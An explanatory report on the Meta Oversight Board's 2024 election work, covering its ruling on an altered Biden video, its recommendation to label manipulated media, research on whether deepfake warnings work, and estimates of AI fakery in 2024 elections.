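# The Oversight Board's 2024 work on deepfakes and election integrity

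## What the Oversight Board can do, and why it focused on elections in 2024

The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It took its first cases in October 2020. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and it can advise the company to change its rules. In 2024, when at least 80 countries were due to vote, the Board focused on elections. It ruled on an altered video of President Joe Biden and published a white paper on moderating content during elections. It also recommended that Meta label manipulated media instead of removing it. Manipulated media means images, audio or video that someone has created or altered so that they may pass as authentic. Meta began labelling in May of that year. In June 2025, a case about a fake audio clip from Iraqi Kurdistan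 let the Board see how the labels had performed.

### Who sits on the Board, and who pays for it

According to the Oversight Board's white paper, *Content Moderation in a Historic Election Year* (2024), the Board had 22 members in May 2024, all experts in human rights and free expression, from different parts of the world and the political spectrum. The Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) allows 11 to 40 members, each of whom can serve up to three three-year terms. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other founding members jointly with them. Since then, a committee of the Board has selected candidates, though Meta and members of the public may propose names.

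Meta pays for all this, but not directly. It puts money into a trust, and the trust owns a company that pays the members and employs the staff. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has put in. The company committed $130 million at the launch in 2020, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, and Meta (2022) reported a further $150 million, over three years, in July 2022. In 2024 it added $30 million, which was to cover operations through 2027, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). (MediaPost describes the 2024 commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years. That would be a much larger sum, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.)

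The trust protects the Board's members from some kinds of pressure. Its trustees formally appoint members and can dismiss them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case, and Meta can't take back money because it dislikes a ruling. But Meta appoints the trustees. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), it may also decline the Board's requests for information on grounds such as privacy or technical feasibility, and it decides on future funding after reading the trust's annual reports. Because the Board needs that funding to continue, it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company it judges.

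That worry has become less hypothetical. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. In May 2026, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had committed money through 2028. Quartz (2026), citing the technology site Engadget, reported that only part of the 2028 money had arrived. These accounts bear on the Board's incentives but are not evidence that Meta has steered any ruling, and the Board did overturn the company's decision in the Kurdistan case.

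Other critics doubt the Board's influence more than its independence. The National (2025) reported that some believe the Board lost clout when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided to phase out independent fact-checkers. The Board partly agreed in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, writing that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like" and that no other platform had followed Meta's example. *Meta's Oversight Board* (Wong and Floridi, 2022) found that academic opinion of the Board already ranged from praise to criticism.

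### How a case gets to a ruling

In a hypothetical example, a Facebook user posts a video a week before a national election. In it, a candidate appears to say that she has taken money from a mining company. She actually said that she had never taken it, but someone cut out the word "never". The video is a cheap fake, which is manipulated media made with ordinary editing, such as cutting or looping a clip. If the same person had used AI to clone the candidate's voice and fake a confession, the result would be a deepfake, which is manipulated media made or altered with AI.

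A viewer who remembers the speech reports the post to Meta. Quite possibly no human looks at the report (in both the Biden and the Kurdistan cases, Meta closed the first report without review). The viewer appeals to Meta, and Meta stands by its decision to leave the video up. The viewer then has 15 days to appeal to the Board. If Meta had removed the video instead, the person who posted it could have done the same. Meta can also refer cases to the Board on its own initiative.

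The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) sets out how appeals were selected for review in 2024. Staff filter the appeals and draw up a longlist. A selection committee of at least five Board members cuts this to a shortlist, which goes to Meta's lawyers. They may remove cases that are ineligible under the bylaws, for instance because a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability. The committee then selects from the remaining cases, by majority vote if it can't agree.

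If the mining video gets through these steps, it goes to a panel of five members, at least one of them from the region the video mainly affects. The panelists, whose names the Board keeps private, can question Meta, invite public comments and commission research on the country's politics or language. They try to reach consensus, but a majority is enough, and nobody may abstain. The draft decision then goes to every member of the Board. A majority must approve it, and a majority can also send the case back to a new panel.

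The ruling on the video is binding. Meta has seven days to carry it out, unless doing so would break the law, and must also consider whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context. The panel may also make non-binding recommendations about Meta's policies, to which Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days. In a case from Cambodia, the Oversight Board required Meta to remove a post in which the then prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened the political opposition. It also recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months, which Meta decided not to do.

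By the time the Board rules, the election in the example is long over. In 2024, the Board aimed to rule within 90 days of receiving an appeal. The 2025 bylaws count from a later point, when the Board publishes its selection of a case. The Kurdistan ruling was late even by that measure, coming 117 days after selection and eight months after the vote. The Board can expedite urgent cases, with a limit of 30 days, and in 2024 it issued two expedited decisions, on the crisis that followed Venezuela's election. For most election content, though, a ruling on one post comes too late to help the voters who saw it, so any effect the Board has on elections will come mostly through recommendations that Meta adopts in time for later ones.

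The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and only eight of them were referrals from Meta. It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, though some of those decisions, including the Biden ruling, began as appeals in 2023. That ratio slightly overstates how often an appeal leads to a full decision, because 31 of the 65 were summary decisions, short rulings on cases in which Meta had already admitted its mistake and reversed itself. The rest were 32 standard decisions and two expedited ones.

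The Board picks a handful of cases that seem likely to have wider importance and uses them to argue for changes in policy, so it is not an appeals court for ordinary users. It made 48 recommendations in 2024, bringing the total since 2021 to 317. By its own count, 74% of the 317 fall into a generous category that includes advice Meta has carried out, advice it is still working on, and things Meta reports it was already doing.

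### The human rights test

The panel would first check the mining video against Meta's own content rules. It would then check the decision, and the rule behind it, against international human rights standards, above all the protection of freedom of expression in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. The treaty binds states, not companies, but the Board applies it to Meta because the company committed in 2021 to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework.

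Article 19 allows limits on speech only if they pass the three-part test. The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) describes the test in full.

*Legality* requires the rule to be public and clear enough for users to predict what will happen if they post something. A ban on "harmful political videos" would fail because nobody could tell in advance whether it covered the mining clip.

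The limit must have a *legitimate aim*, meaning that it must serve one of the purposes the treaty recognises, such as protecting other people's rights. On the Board's reading, preventing people from being misled is not enough by itself. Campaigns are full of claims that one side calls misleading and the other calls true, and a company that removed everything misleading would have to judge all of them. Meta would need to name some further harm the mining clip might do.

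*Necessity and proportionality* require that the measure be capable of preventing the harm and be the least intrusive one that would. If labeling the video as altered would protect viewers well enough, Meta shouldn't delete it.

In election cases, the further harm is usually to rights under Article 25 of the same treaty, which protects the right to vote and to take part in public affairs. A voter who believes the fake confession may vote differently because of it, and the Board accepts that protecting voters' rights under Article 25 is a legitimate aim. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, regards free communication between citizens and candidates as essential to the right to vote, so a platform that deletes political speech too readily may also damage that right.

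This is why so much of the argument is about necessity, and why the Board tends to favor a label at that stage. The reasoning is also most open to challenge there, because it assumes that people will see the label in time, in a language they read, and take some notice of it, which is a factual claim that treaty interpretation can't establish.

### Why elections came first

On 20 October 2022, the Oversight Board announced seven strategic priorities, including "Elections and civic space". The others were crises and conflicts, gender, hate speech against marginalized groups, governments' use of Meta's platforms, fair treatment of users, and automated enforcement. The Board chose them after analysing the appeals it had received and the problems users faced around the world.

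Under its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024), the Oversight Board selects cases partly by its strategic priorities. It also looks for cases that are significant for public discourse and affect a substantial number of people. The Board has told Meta that it expects the company to consider the priorities when referring cases. An appeal about a doctored campaign video therefore has an advantage over an equally well-founded appeal about, for example, an advertisement for prescription drugs.

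I doubt anyone could have read this priority straight off the numbers.

In 2024, users' appeals to restore a post most often concerned bullying and harassment (22.3% of those appeals), adult nudity and sexual activity (17.7%), and violence and incitement (17.4%). Misinformation was not in the top five. Some election disputes will fall under those categories, but the Board focused on elections more because of the stakes than because of the number of complaints.

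In October 2023 the Oversight Board consulted civil society groups, academics, intergovernmental organisations and other experts on manipulated media and elections. The experts and the members of the public who commented on the Biden case broadly agreed that cheap fakes, which can be made by editing a video on most phones, were still more common than deepfakes and not necessarily less misleading.

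Timing was another reason to focus on elections in 2024. Bangladesh, Pakistan, Indonesia and Taiwan all voted in the first three months of the year, and India, South Africa, Mexico, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were due to vote later. A change that Meta made to its rules in the spring could still apply to dozens of elections that year.

### Timeline, October 2023 to June 2025

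The Kurdistan clip appeared five months after the white paper, too late to shape the Board's 2024 advice, though it could be used to test it. The date given below for the white paper is the date of NDTV's report, *Independent Oversight Board Warns Against Online Abuses, Deepfakes During Global Polls* (2024). The dates for the Kurdistan case come from the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2025).

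| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Expert consultation on manipulated media and elections |
| 5 February 2024 | Ruling on the altered Biden video |
| April 2024 | Meta's announcement of its new approach to labels |
| 2 May 2024 | White paper on elections |
| May 2024 | First "Made with AI" labels |
| July 2024 | Change of the label's name to "AI Info" |
| October 2024 | Release of the Kurdistan audio clip |
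| 20 October 2024 | Iraqi Kurdistan's parliamentary election |
| 27 February 2025 | Selection of the Kurdistan case |
| 24 June 2025 | Ruling on the Kurdistan audio clip |

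## The Biden video ruling and its three recommendations

On 5 February 2024, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave an altered video of President Biden on Facebook. It also found that the rule Meta had applied was bad, and most of the ruling is about that rule.

### A seven-second clip

In October 2022, Biden voted in the US midterm elections with his adult granddaughter, who was voting for the first time. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. She showed him where to put hers, and he stuck it above her chest and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment when his hand touched her, so that he appeared to be groping her, and copies of the edited clip went viral in January 2023.

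In May 2023, after other copies had already circulated, a Facebook user posted the copy that later reached the Board. It had a sexual song lyric on the soundtrack and a caption that called Biden a "sick pedophile" and his voters "mentally unwell". The post got about 30 views and no shares. According to the Oversight Board, another user reported it as hate speech, and Meta closed the report without review. That user appealed, a human reviewer decided that the post broke no rule, and the user took the case to the Board.

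Meta's outside fact-checkers had already rated many posts containing the same clip. Those ratings didn't carry over to this post because they covered the video and caption together, and Meta's matching software labelled only posts that repeated both. Meta also puts viral posts first in the fact-checkers' queue, so a post with 30 views had little chance of getting its own rating.

### Meta's 2020 rule

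Facebook (now Meta) announced its rule on manipulated media on 6 January 2020. The rule would not have banned a video that had gone viral the year before, which was slightly altered to make Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seem drunk. Fortune (2020) reported that the video's makers hadn't used AI and that Facebook had decided to leave it up.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the conditions. Facebook would remove a video only if someone had used AI to merge, replace or superimpose content on it, and only if an average person wouldn't notice the editing and would probably come away thinking that the subject had said words they never said. Parody and satire were exempt. So were videos whose editors had only left out words or changed their order. Bickert (2020), in *Testimony of Monika Bickert*, told a congressional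 subcommittee two days later that the rule was aimed at "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people". (Bickert was Facebook's vice president for global policy management.)

These conditions give odd results for the candidate in the earlier example, who said that she had never taken money from a mining company. A video of her speech with the word "never" cut out could stay up because of the exemption for omitted words, even though the cut reverses her meaning. An AI-made video of her confessing would have to come down, but an AI-made audio recording of her confessing could stay up, though any of the three might lose her the same number of votes.

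The Board agreed with Meta that the Biden clip met neither the AI condition nor the speech condition. Its maker had used ordinary editing, and Biden doesn't appear to say anything in it. Most members also thought viewers would easily notice the loop, though a minority thought it could still mislead an average user.

Meta had concluded that the caption wasn't hate speech, because it didn't attack Biden for a characteristic such as race or religion. The company's bullying rule allows people to accuse adults of crimes, even in contemptuous terms, and most of the Board agreed that "sick pedophile" was such an accusation.

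### Why the Board thought the rule failed

The Board then applied the three-part test to the rule itself, and found problems at every step.

On legality, Meta had published the rule in two places, on its own page and among its misinformation rules, with no link between them. The two versions differed in their wording and the reasons they gave. One seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it banned videos that would mislead people into believing that AI had made them, presumably the opposite of what Meta meant. On the standalone page, Meta also stated that enforcement needed additional context, which at Meta usually means that only specialist teams apply a rule. The other version left this out, so users had no way to know who would judge their videos.

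Meta said it aimed to stop misleading videos from spreading quickly. It added that, according to experts, further discussion often can't correct the false beliefs such videos create, but it gave no evidence for this. The Board's larger objection was that Meta had named no harm beyond people being misled, and had not tied the rule to voters' rights or any other legitimate aim. The Board wanted Meta to state which harms it had in mind, not to add new ones to the rule, especially since other rules already deal with many possible harms, such as incitement and bullying.

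On necessity, the Board argued that in most cases a label would serve the same purpose as removal while restricting speech less. Meta could label a video as altered without judging whether its message was true. A mistaken label also does less harm than a mistaken removal. The Board added that removal can "sow distrust and fuel accusations of coverup and bias", a plausible claim for which it offered no data. Meta could still remove false information about how to vote, because a separate rule on voter interference covers it.

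The Board wanted Meta to apply these labels without waiting for fact-checkers, whose capacity varies widely by language and country. It was also concerned that when a fact-checker rates a post as false or altered, Meta shows the post to fewer people without telling the person who posted it or offering an appeal.

### The limits on speech, video and AI

Meta said that when it wrote the rule, it considered faked speech the most misleading kind of video and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true in 2024, because tools for faking people's actions had improved and spread. A video that shows a politician doing something disgraceful can do as much harm as one with disgraceful speech.

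The exclusion of audio was probably the most serious gap. Fake audio is harder to spot than fake video because there is no face or lip movement to check. In the Oversight Board's press release, co-chair Michael McConnell called audio fakes "one of the most potent forms of electoral disinformation". In January 2024, for example, callers used an AI imitation of Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire that they didn't need to vote in the state's presidential primary, according to Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media*.

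Almost everyone the Board consulted thought the rule should apply regardless of how a fake was made, not only to fakes made with AI. Later evidence supports them. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 participants, using fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos, whether cheap fakes or deepfakes, substantially damaged the politician's reputation and people's intention to vote for the politician, but text-only fakes did not.

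The Board also argued for ignoring the technique because nobody can feasibly distinguish AI-made content, at scale, from authentic content or from content altered by other means. If so, Meta will also struggle to work out which videos need a label, which is a problem for the Board's own proposal. The ruling describes what should happen once Meta has identified a video as manipulated, but gives little guidance on how Meta would identify one without fact-checkers.

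By the same logic, the rule should have covered photographs, and the Board accepted this in principle. It left them out for the time being because there are so many. If Meta labelled only a small share of altered photographs, people might assume that the unlabelled ones were genuine. Labels also seem to become less effective as people see more of them, according to evidence Meta had given the Board in an earlier review of its COVID-19 misinformation rules. Labelling many photographs could therefore weaken the labels on video and audio. The Board encouraged Meta to study the question and to add photographs later if it could enforce the rule properly.

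### The case for removal

Some members would have taken the post down even under the existing standards. They argued that a false video isn't protected speech if viewers might mistake it for evidence of a serious crime. They considered the video defamatory and directly harmful to election integrity, and thought nothing milder than removal would prevent those harms. Unlike the majority, they also thought that the caption's words "sick pedophile", when paired with faked evidence, were a malicious personal attack, which Meta's bullying rule forbids, rather than an accusation of a crime.

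The majority answers in several parts of the ruling. Human rights standards give political speech especially strong protection, even when it is deeply offensive or wrong. The caption, however nasty, was part of the discussion of a public figure. The loop was obvious, so if the video misled anyone, it wasn't through disguised editing. When people are wrong about whether a video is authentic, a label can usually correct them. The majority doesn't respond directly on defamation.

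It's also a little unclear what the majority wanted for this clip. The press release called on Meta to label such content in future, but if an obvious loop doesn't deceive people about whether a video is authentic, it's hard to see why the clip would need a label.

### The three recommendations

The Board attached a test to each recommendation, by which it would judge whether Meta had carried it out.

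1. Meta should reconsider the scope of its manipulated media policy, so that it covers audio as well as audiovisual content, covers people shown doing things they never did as well as saying things they never said, and applies "regardless of the method of creation or alteration". *Measure of success:* the policy reflects these changes.
2. Meta must bring the policy together in one place and spell out which harms it is meant to prevent, apart from users being misled. The Board's example is interference with people's rights to vote and to take part in public affairs. *Measure of success:* Meta changes the policy accordingly.
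3. Meta should stop removing manipulated media that violates no other policy, and should instead apply a label indicating that the content "is significantly altered and may mislead". The label should be on the media itself (at the bottom of a video, for example), not on the whole post, and on every identical copy on the platform. *Measure of success:* Meta launches the labels and provides data on how many times it applied them in the first 90 days.

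Putting the label on the media would close the loophole that left this copy of the Biden clip unlabelled. Meta had been wary of labelling every copy of a video because a caption can change a post's meaning, for instance by pointing out that the video is fake. But a label saying the video was altered would still be accurate on such a post.

In April 2024, Meta announced that it would implement all three.

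### Do labels prevent the harm?

None of these measures concerns what viewers believe. Meta could satisfy the third by publishing a count, even if nobody noticed the labels. But the Board's argument about necessity depends on labels working, and the ruling contains very little evidence that they do. Experiments published since then provide some evidence on whether labels work.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a label close to the one the Board proposed. In one of its two survey experiments, 4,356 Americans each saw a social media post with a misleading AI-made image, either unlabelled or with one of five labels. A label that described the image as "edited or digitally altered" and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). If beliefs follow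 a bell curve, that moves the average viewer down to about the 39th percentile of people who saw no label. In the other experiment, with 3,223 people, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by only 0.14 standard deviations. The plain label did not measurably change people's willingness to share the post in either experiment.

Labels have a modest effect, which may be smaller in a real feed. The label was a small banner under the image, and some participants admitted they had missed it at first. The experiments also used still images, the medium the Board had left out.

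*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. They then rated whether he was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake with no warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who had first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake averaged 0.62. A control group, which watched a version with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words, averaged −0.29. The warning therefore removed a little under two-thirds of the video's influence, but the warned group's average was still 0.60 standard deviations above the control group's.

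The video influenced even people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who were warned agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on what the official said in it to conclude that he was guilty.

The fictional setting may explain some of the result. Because the official was invented, participants had no other evidence to go on, and a fake confession in a made-up story can look like a clue. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations. Their groups were also small, with only 34 people in the warned deepfake group of the second experiment.

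A larger follow-up found much the same result, again with a fictional politician. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, recruited 1,250 people in the UK for each of two experiments. Most watched a deepfake in which a witness accused the politician of a hit-and-run. A warning shown for at least five seconds before the video clearly lowered ratings of the politician's guilt. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second, excluding variation due to the other factors the researchers tested. But people who saw the warning and the video still rated the politician guiltier than people who saw no video did. Together, the warning and a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

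Spearing and colleagues suggest that people want to know who was driving, and that a warning takes away the only answer they have without supplying another. If that's right, explaining what happened should work better than a bare label. Dan's results fit this, since a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced, and in some cases eliminated, the damage from the fake scandal videos. This is a problem for the Board, which favored labels partly because Meta could apply them without fact-checkers. However, in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes (corrections written by other users) on 1,018 people in the Netherlands and found no significant difference between them overall.

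Later research supports the Board's worry about patchy labelling. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people and found that labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the false claims that went with them. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. If video works the same way, a platform that labels only AI content will make fakes made without AI, like the Biden clip, more convincing. The recommendation to use labels would then be safe only if Meta also followed the one to cover every method of alteration. Getting people to disclose their use of AI may be difficult too, because labelled posts can attract less engagement, as *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out.

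These findings partly support the minority, because a label doesn't prevent all of the harm. They don't show that removal would do better, since none of the experiments compared the two, and removal comes too late for anyone who has already watched the video. A label is probably enough for a crude loop that most viewers can spot. The argument for labels is much weaker in the case of a convincing fake confession that appears two days before a vote, when a third of its effect could be enough to change the result. The Board's reasoning allows for such an exception, because it claimed only that labels would suffice "in most cases", but its third recommendation does not.

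## The May 2024 white paper on moderating elections

Three months after the Biden ruling, the Oversight Board published *Content Moderation in a Historic Election Year*, which draws on the Board's past cases to advise the whole social media industry. Board members Michael McConnell, Pamela San Martín and Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei developed it, and the full Board reviewed it.

The paper reviews more than a dozen of the Board's earlier decisions and policy opinions, all of them about Meta. Such cases can show how moderation goes wrong but not how often, because the Board doesn't pick them at random. The Board did no new research for the paper, such as running a survey, collecting data from other platforms or testing whether any measure works. The paper has less force than the Board's recommendations to Meta, because no company has to reply to it.

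### The nine lessons

| Theme | Lessons for companies | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and equal standards | Put enough resources into enforcement before, during and after elections. Apply basic standards everywhere, including in less lucrative markets. | Brazilian general's speech |
| Incitement by leaders | Send political speech that incites violence to human reviewers quickly, and punish repeat abusers. | Cambodian prime minister |
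| Government pressure and over-enforcement | Don't let governments use vague reasons to suppress critics. Name the real-world harm behind any limit on speech. Protect journalists, civil society and the opposition from abuse and from mistaken removals. | Iran protest slogan |
| Manipulated media and coordinated disinformation | Set clear standards for deepfakes and cheap fakes. Give priority to coordinated campaigns that undermine elections. | Altered video of President Biden |
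| Transparency | Be open about preventive measures and about errors. | Brazilian general's speech |

The Brazilian case shows that enforcement can fail even when the rule is clear. On 3 January 2023, two days after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office, a Facebook user posted a video of a general who supported the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro. In it, he urged people to go to Congress and the Supreme Court. The video also showed a picture of a fire outside those buildings, with text calling on viewers to storm them. According to the Oversight Board's *Brazilian general's speech* (2023), users reported the video seven times in two days, and seven moderators decided to leave it up. On 8 January, Bolsonaro's supporters broke into both buildings and the presidential offices. Meta removed the video on 20 January, after the Board had shortlisted the case.

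The white paper stresses expertise in local languages and politics. But Meta told the Board that all seven moderators were fluent in Portuguese and knew enough about Brazil to review the content. If that's right, hiring more people like them wouldn't have helped much. The more obvious failure is that none of them passed the video to specialists. The paper has less evidence for its lesson on neglected countries, mainly a civil society group's reports of problems with political ads in Myanmar and Kenya. The Kurdistan audio clip later tested that lesson more directly.

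In the Cambodian case, the Board rejected the idea that Hun Sen's threats were newsworthy enough to stay up, because his government was already cracking down on the opposition and the threats were likely to lead to physical harm. The paper advises companies to suspend, if necessary, politicians who repeatedly break the rules. Meta had already refused to suspend Hun Sen, which the Board called a potentially dangerous precedent for other rulers.

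Iranian protesters also used violent words, but the Board wanted Meta to leave their posts up. Their slogan "marg bar Khamenei" literally means "death to Khamenei", the country's Supreme Leader at the time, and Meta had treated it as incitement and removed many posts containing it. The Board considered it a rhetorical expression of discontent, not a credible threat. The two cases differ in the likelihood of harm, which a moderator can't judge from the wording alone.

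Governments can cause over-enforcement too. In one case, Meta removed a lawful piece of drill music at the request of a British police force. Meta now tells users when it has removed their content because of a government request. The Board first recommended in 2021 that Meta publish how many government requests it receives to remove content under its own rules, but in early 2025 Meta was still working out how to count them.

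The Board's own record here isn't entirely consistent. In two cases from Greece's 2023 elections, most members supported removing campaign posts that referred to people and groups on Meta's secret list of dangerous organizations and individuals. It's hard to see how a candidate could follow a rule that depends on a secret list. The legality part of the three-part test addresses this very problem, but the white paper mentions only that the rules "could be clearer".

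Meta soon made another mistake of the kind the Board had warned about. In August 2024, a Facebook user posted a doctored poster for the comedy film *Dumb and Dumber*, with the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates for president and vice president, on the two leads. In the image, the two grab each other's nipples through their clothes. The Oversight Board's *Summary Decision on Satirical Harris-Walz Image* (2024) says Meta removed the post under a bullying rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings", then restored it when the Board asked about it. A Meta spokesperson blamed human error, according to The Star's *Facebook should keep up satirical Harris-Walz nipple-pinching post, oversight board says* (2024).

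The Board published its decision about two weeks before the US election. It described the picture as ordinary satire that anyone would recognise at once, and warned that such removals could make it harder to criticise candidates. One restored post is weak evidence of a wider problem, but Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, admitted in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that harmless content came down too often. He also called Meta's error rates "too high", though he didn't give the rates.

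The Board's powers are least suited to the lesson on coordinated campaigns. In the Brazilian case, the Board had found that removing single posts does relatively little against coordinated action. The white paper partly blames Meta's newsfeed and recommendation algorithms, which helped networks of influencers spread disinformation, but the Board can only recommend changes to those algorithms.

### A standard based on harm

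In its lesson on AI, the Board asked companies to decide which harm they want to prevent and to write their rules around it, whether the content is a deepfake or a cheap fake. It argued that rules written around a particular technology soon go out of date.

This lesson is based on the Biden case alone. That crude edit is good evidence that a rule limited to AI will miss some manipulated content, but it's much less useful for deciding how to handle convincing deepfakes. The paper gives no guidance on how confident a company should be that a recording is fake before labelling it.

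The wording is also a little careless. At one point the paper encourages companies to label "AI-generated content", although the Board had told Meta to label significantly altered media regardless of how it was made.

The Board returned to the subject in September 2024. Its second white paper, the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), has a short section on elections that includes some actual deepfakes. In Taiwan, fake audio on YouTube had a politician endorsing another candidate. Fake clips targeted British politicians of several parties, and Indian voters reportedly saw fake endorsements from celebrities and dead politicians. The Board repeated its view from the Biden case that the method of manipulation matters less than the risk that viewers will be misled. (That risk seems to be enough to justify a label, though not removal.)

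In the September paper, the Board urged other platforms to adopt labels like Meta's and to pay for enough human review to support them. It also warned companies against judging their moderation systems mainly by how well they work in English. For example, it doubted that a model trained mostly on machine-translated English would understand jokes in Amharic, which tens of millions of people in Ethiopia speak.

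The same approach leads to removal when the deepfake is a nude image. In July 2024, the Board ruled on AI-made nude images of two public figures, one Indian and one American. It decided that a label wouldn't be enough, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the images, not only from believing they're real. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had told the Board that people use such fakes to attack women's presence in public office. A fake nude of a candidate should therefore come down, even though a fake speech by the same candidate would usually get a label.

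Another case in the September paper suggests that the Board's plan to label every identical copy of a video could spread a mistaken label widely. A reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's matching banks, which find and act on copies automatically. Meta's software then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta didn't take the cartoon out of the bank until the case reached the Board.

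The May paper also says Meta began requiring advertisers to disclose AI-altered content in political ads "partly in response to" the Biden recommendation, but the requirement came first. The paper links to a Meta post from November 2023, and the Board didn't issue the ruling until 5 February 2024. According to Clegg, the requirement had been in force since January. None of the three recommendations in the ruling mentions advertising. The Board was already consulting experts on manipulated media in October 2023, so its interest in the subject may have had some influence on Meta.

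### How much AI fakery appeared in 2024

In December 2024, Clegg reported that the feared surge in election deepfakes had not happened. During the year's major elections, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers rated. In the month before the US vote, Meta also blocked 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of Biden, Harris, Walz, Donald Trump and JD Vance.

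The first figure gives AI fakes on political and social topics as a share of misinformation on all topics, so it can understate their share of misinformation on those topics. Suppose fact-checkers rated 100,000 posts, of which 20,000 were about political or social topics, and 900 of those were AI fakes. The fakes would be 0.9% of the total but 4.5% of the posts on political or social topics.

The figure also depends on which posts fact-checkers reviewed. Meta sends them viral posts first, and a convincing deepfake isn't counted if they don't recognise it as AI. A share of ratings doesn't show how many people saw or believed each fake. The figure covers only "major elections" in ten countries and for the European Parliament, so fakes in Taiwan or Iraqi Kurdistan wouldn't have affected it.

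The 590,000 requests come to nearly 20,000 a day, so there was plenty of demand for pictures of the candidates. Meta didn't report how many people made the requests, how many were for harmless jokes, or how many others got past its filter. Anyone Meta turned away could have tried another company's generator.

Independent counts suggest something similar, though they also have limitations. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 entries in a database of AI use in 2024 elections compiled by the magazine *WIRED*. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reported that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated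 that similar content for each deceptive case could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

They also collected evidence on cheap fakes. In the US election, the News Literacy Project documented seven times as many uses of cheap fakes as of AI-generated content. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. In one Indian video, almost the same as the earlier example of the candidate and the mining company, somebody cut the "not" from opposition politician Rahul Gandhi's statement that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would not win. These ratios are stronger evidence for the Board's insistence on covering cheap fakes than anything in the white paper.

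But a database of 78 cases from around the world surely misses a great deal, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge it may. Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) argued in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that nobody has enough data to conclude much in either direction. Their team at New York University spent months looking for AI in US political communications and found only 71 examples. Political consultants submitted very few. Meta makes advertisers disclose AI use in political ads, but the downloadable data from its public archive left out the disclosures, so the researchers had to look through the ads by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created".

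Counting deceptive fakes may also miss much of what political creators do with AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, partly to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations.

People probably didn't notice a flood of deceptive deepfakes in 2024. It is still unknown how many they missed or whether any single fake mattered in a close local race. The figures are also a poor guide to later elections. By April 2026, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology was urging platforms to renew the commitments they had made for 2024 (*American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, The American Prospect, 2026).

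### Was the Board prepared?

Two months after the white paper, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published *Meta's Oversight Board is unprepared for a historic 2024 election cycle*. In it, West and White (2024) called the Board "woefully underprepared" to moderate election misinformation. They pointed out that 41.8% of its recommendations had been declined, left unfinished or otherwise not acted on by the end of 2023. They also criticised Meta for cutting its safety staff and spending far too little on tackling misinformation in languages other than English.

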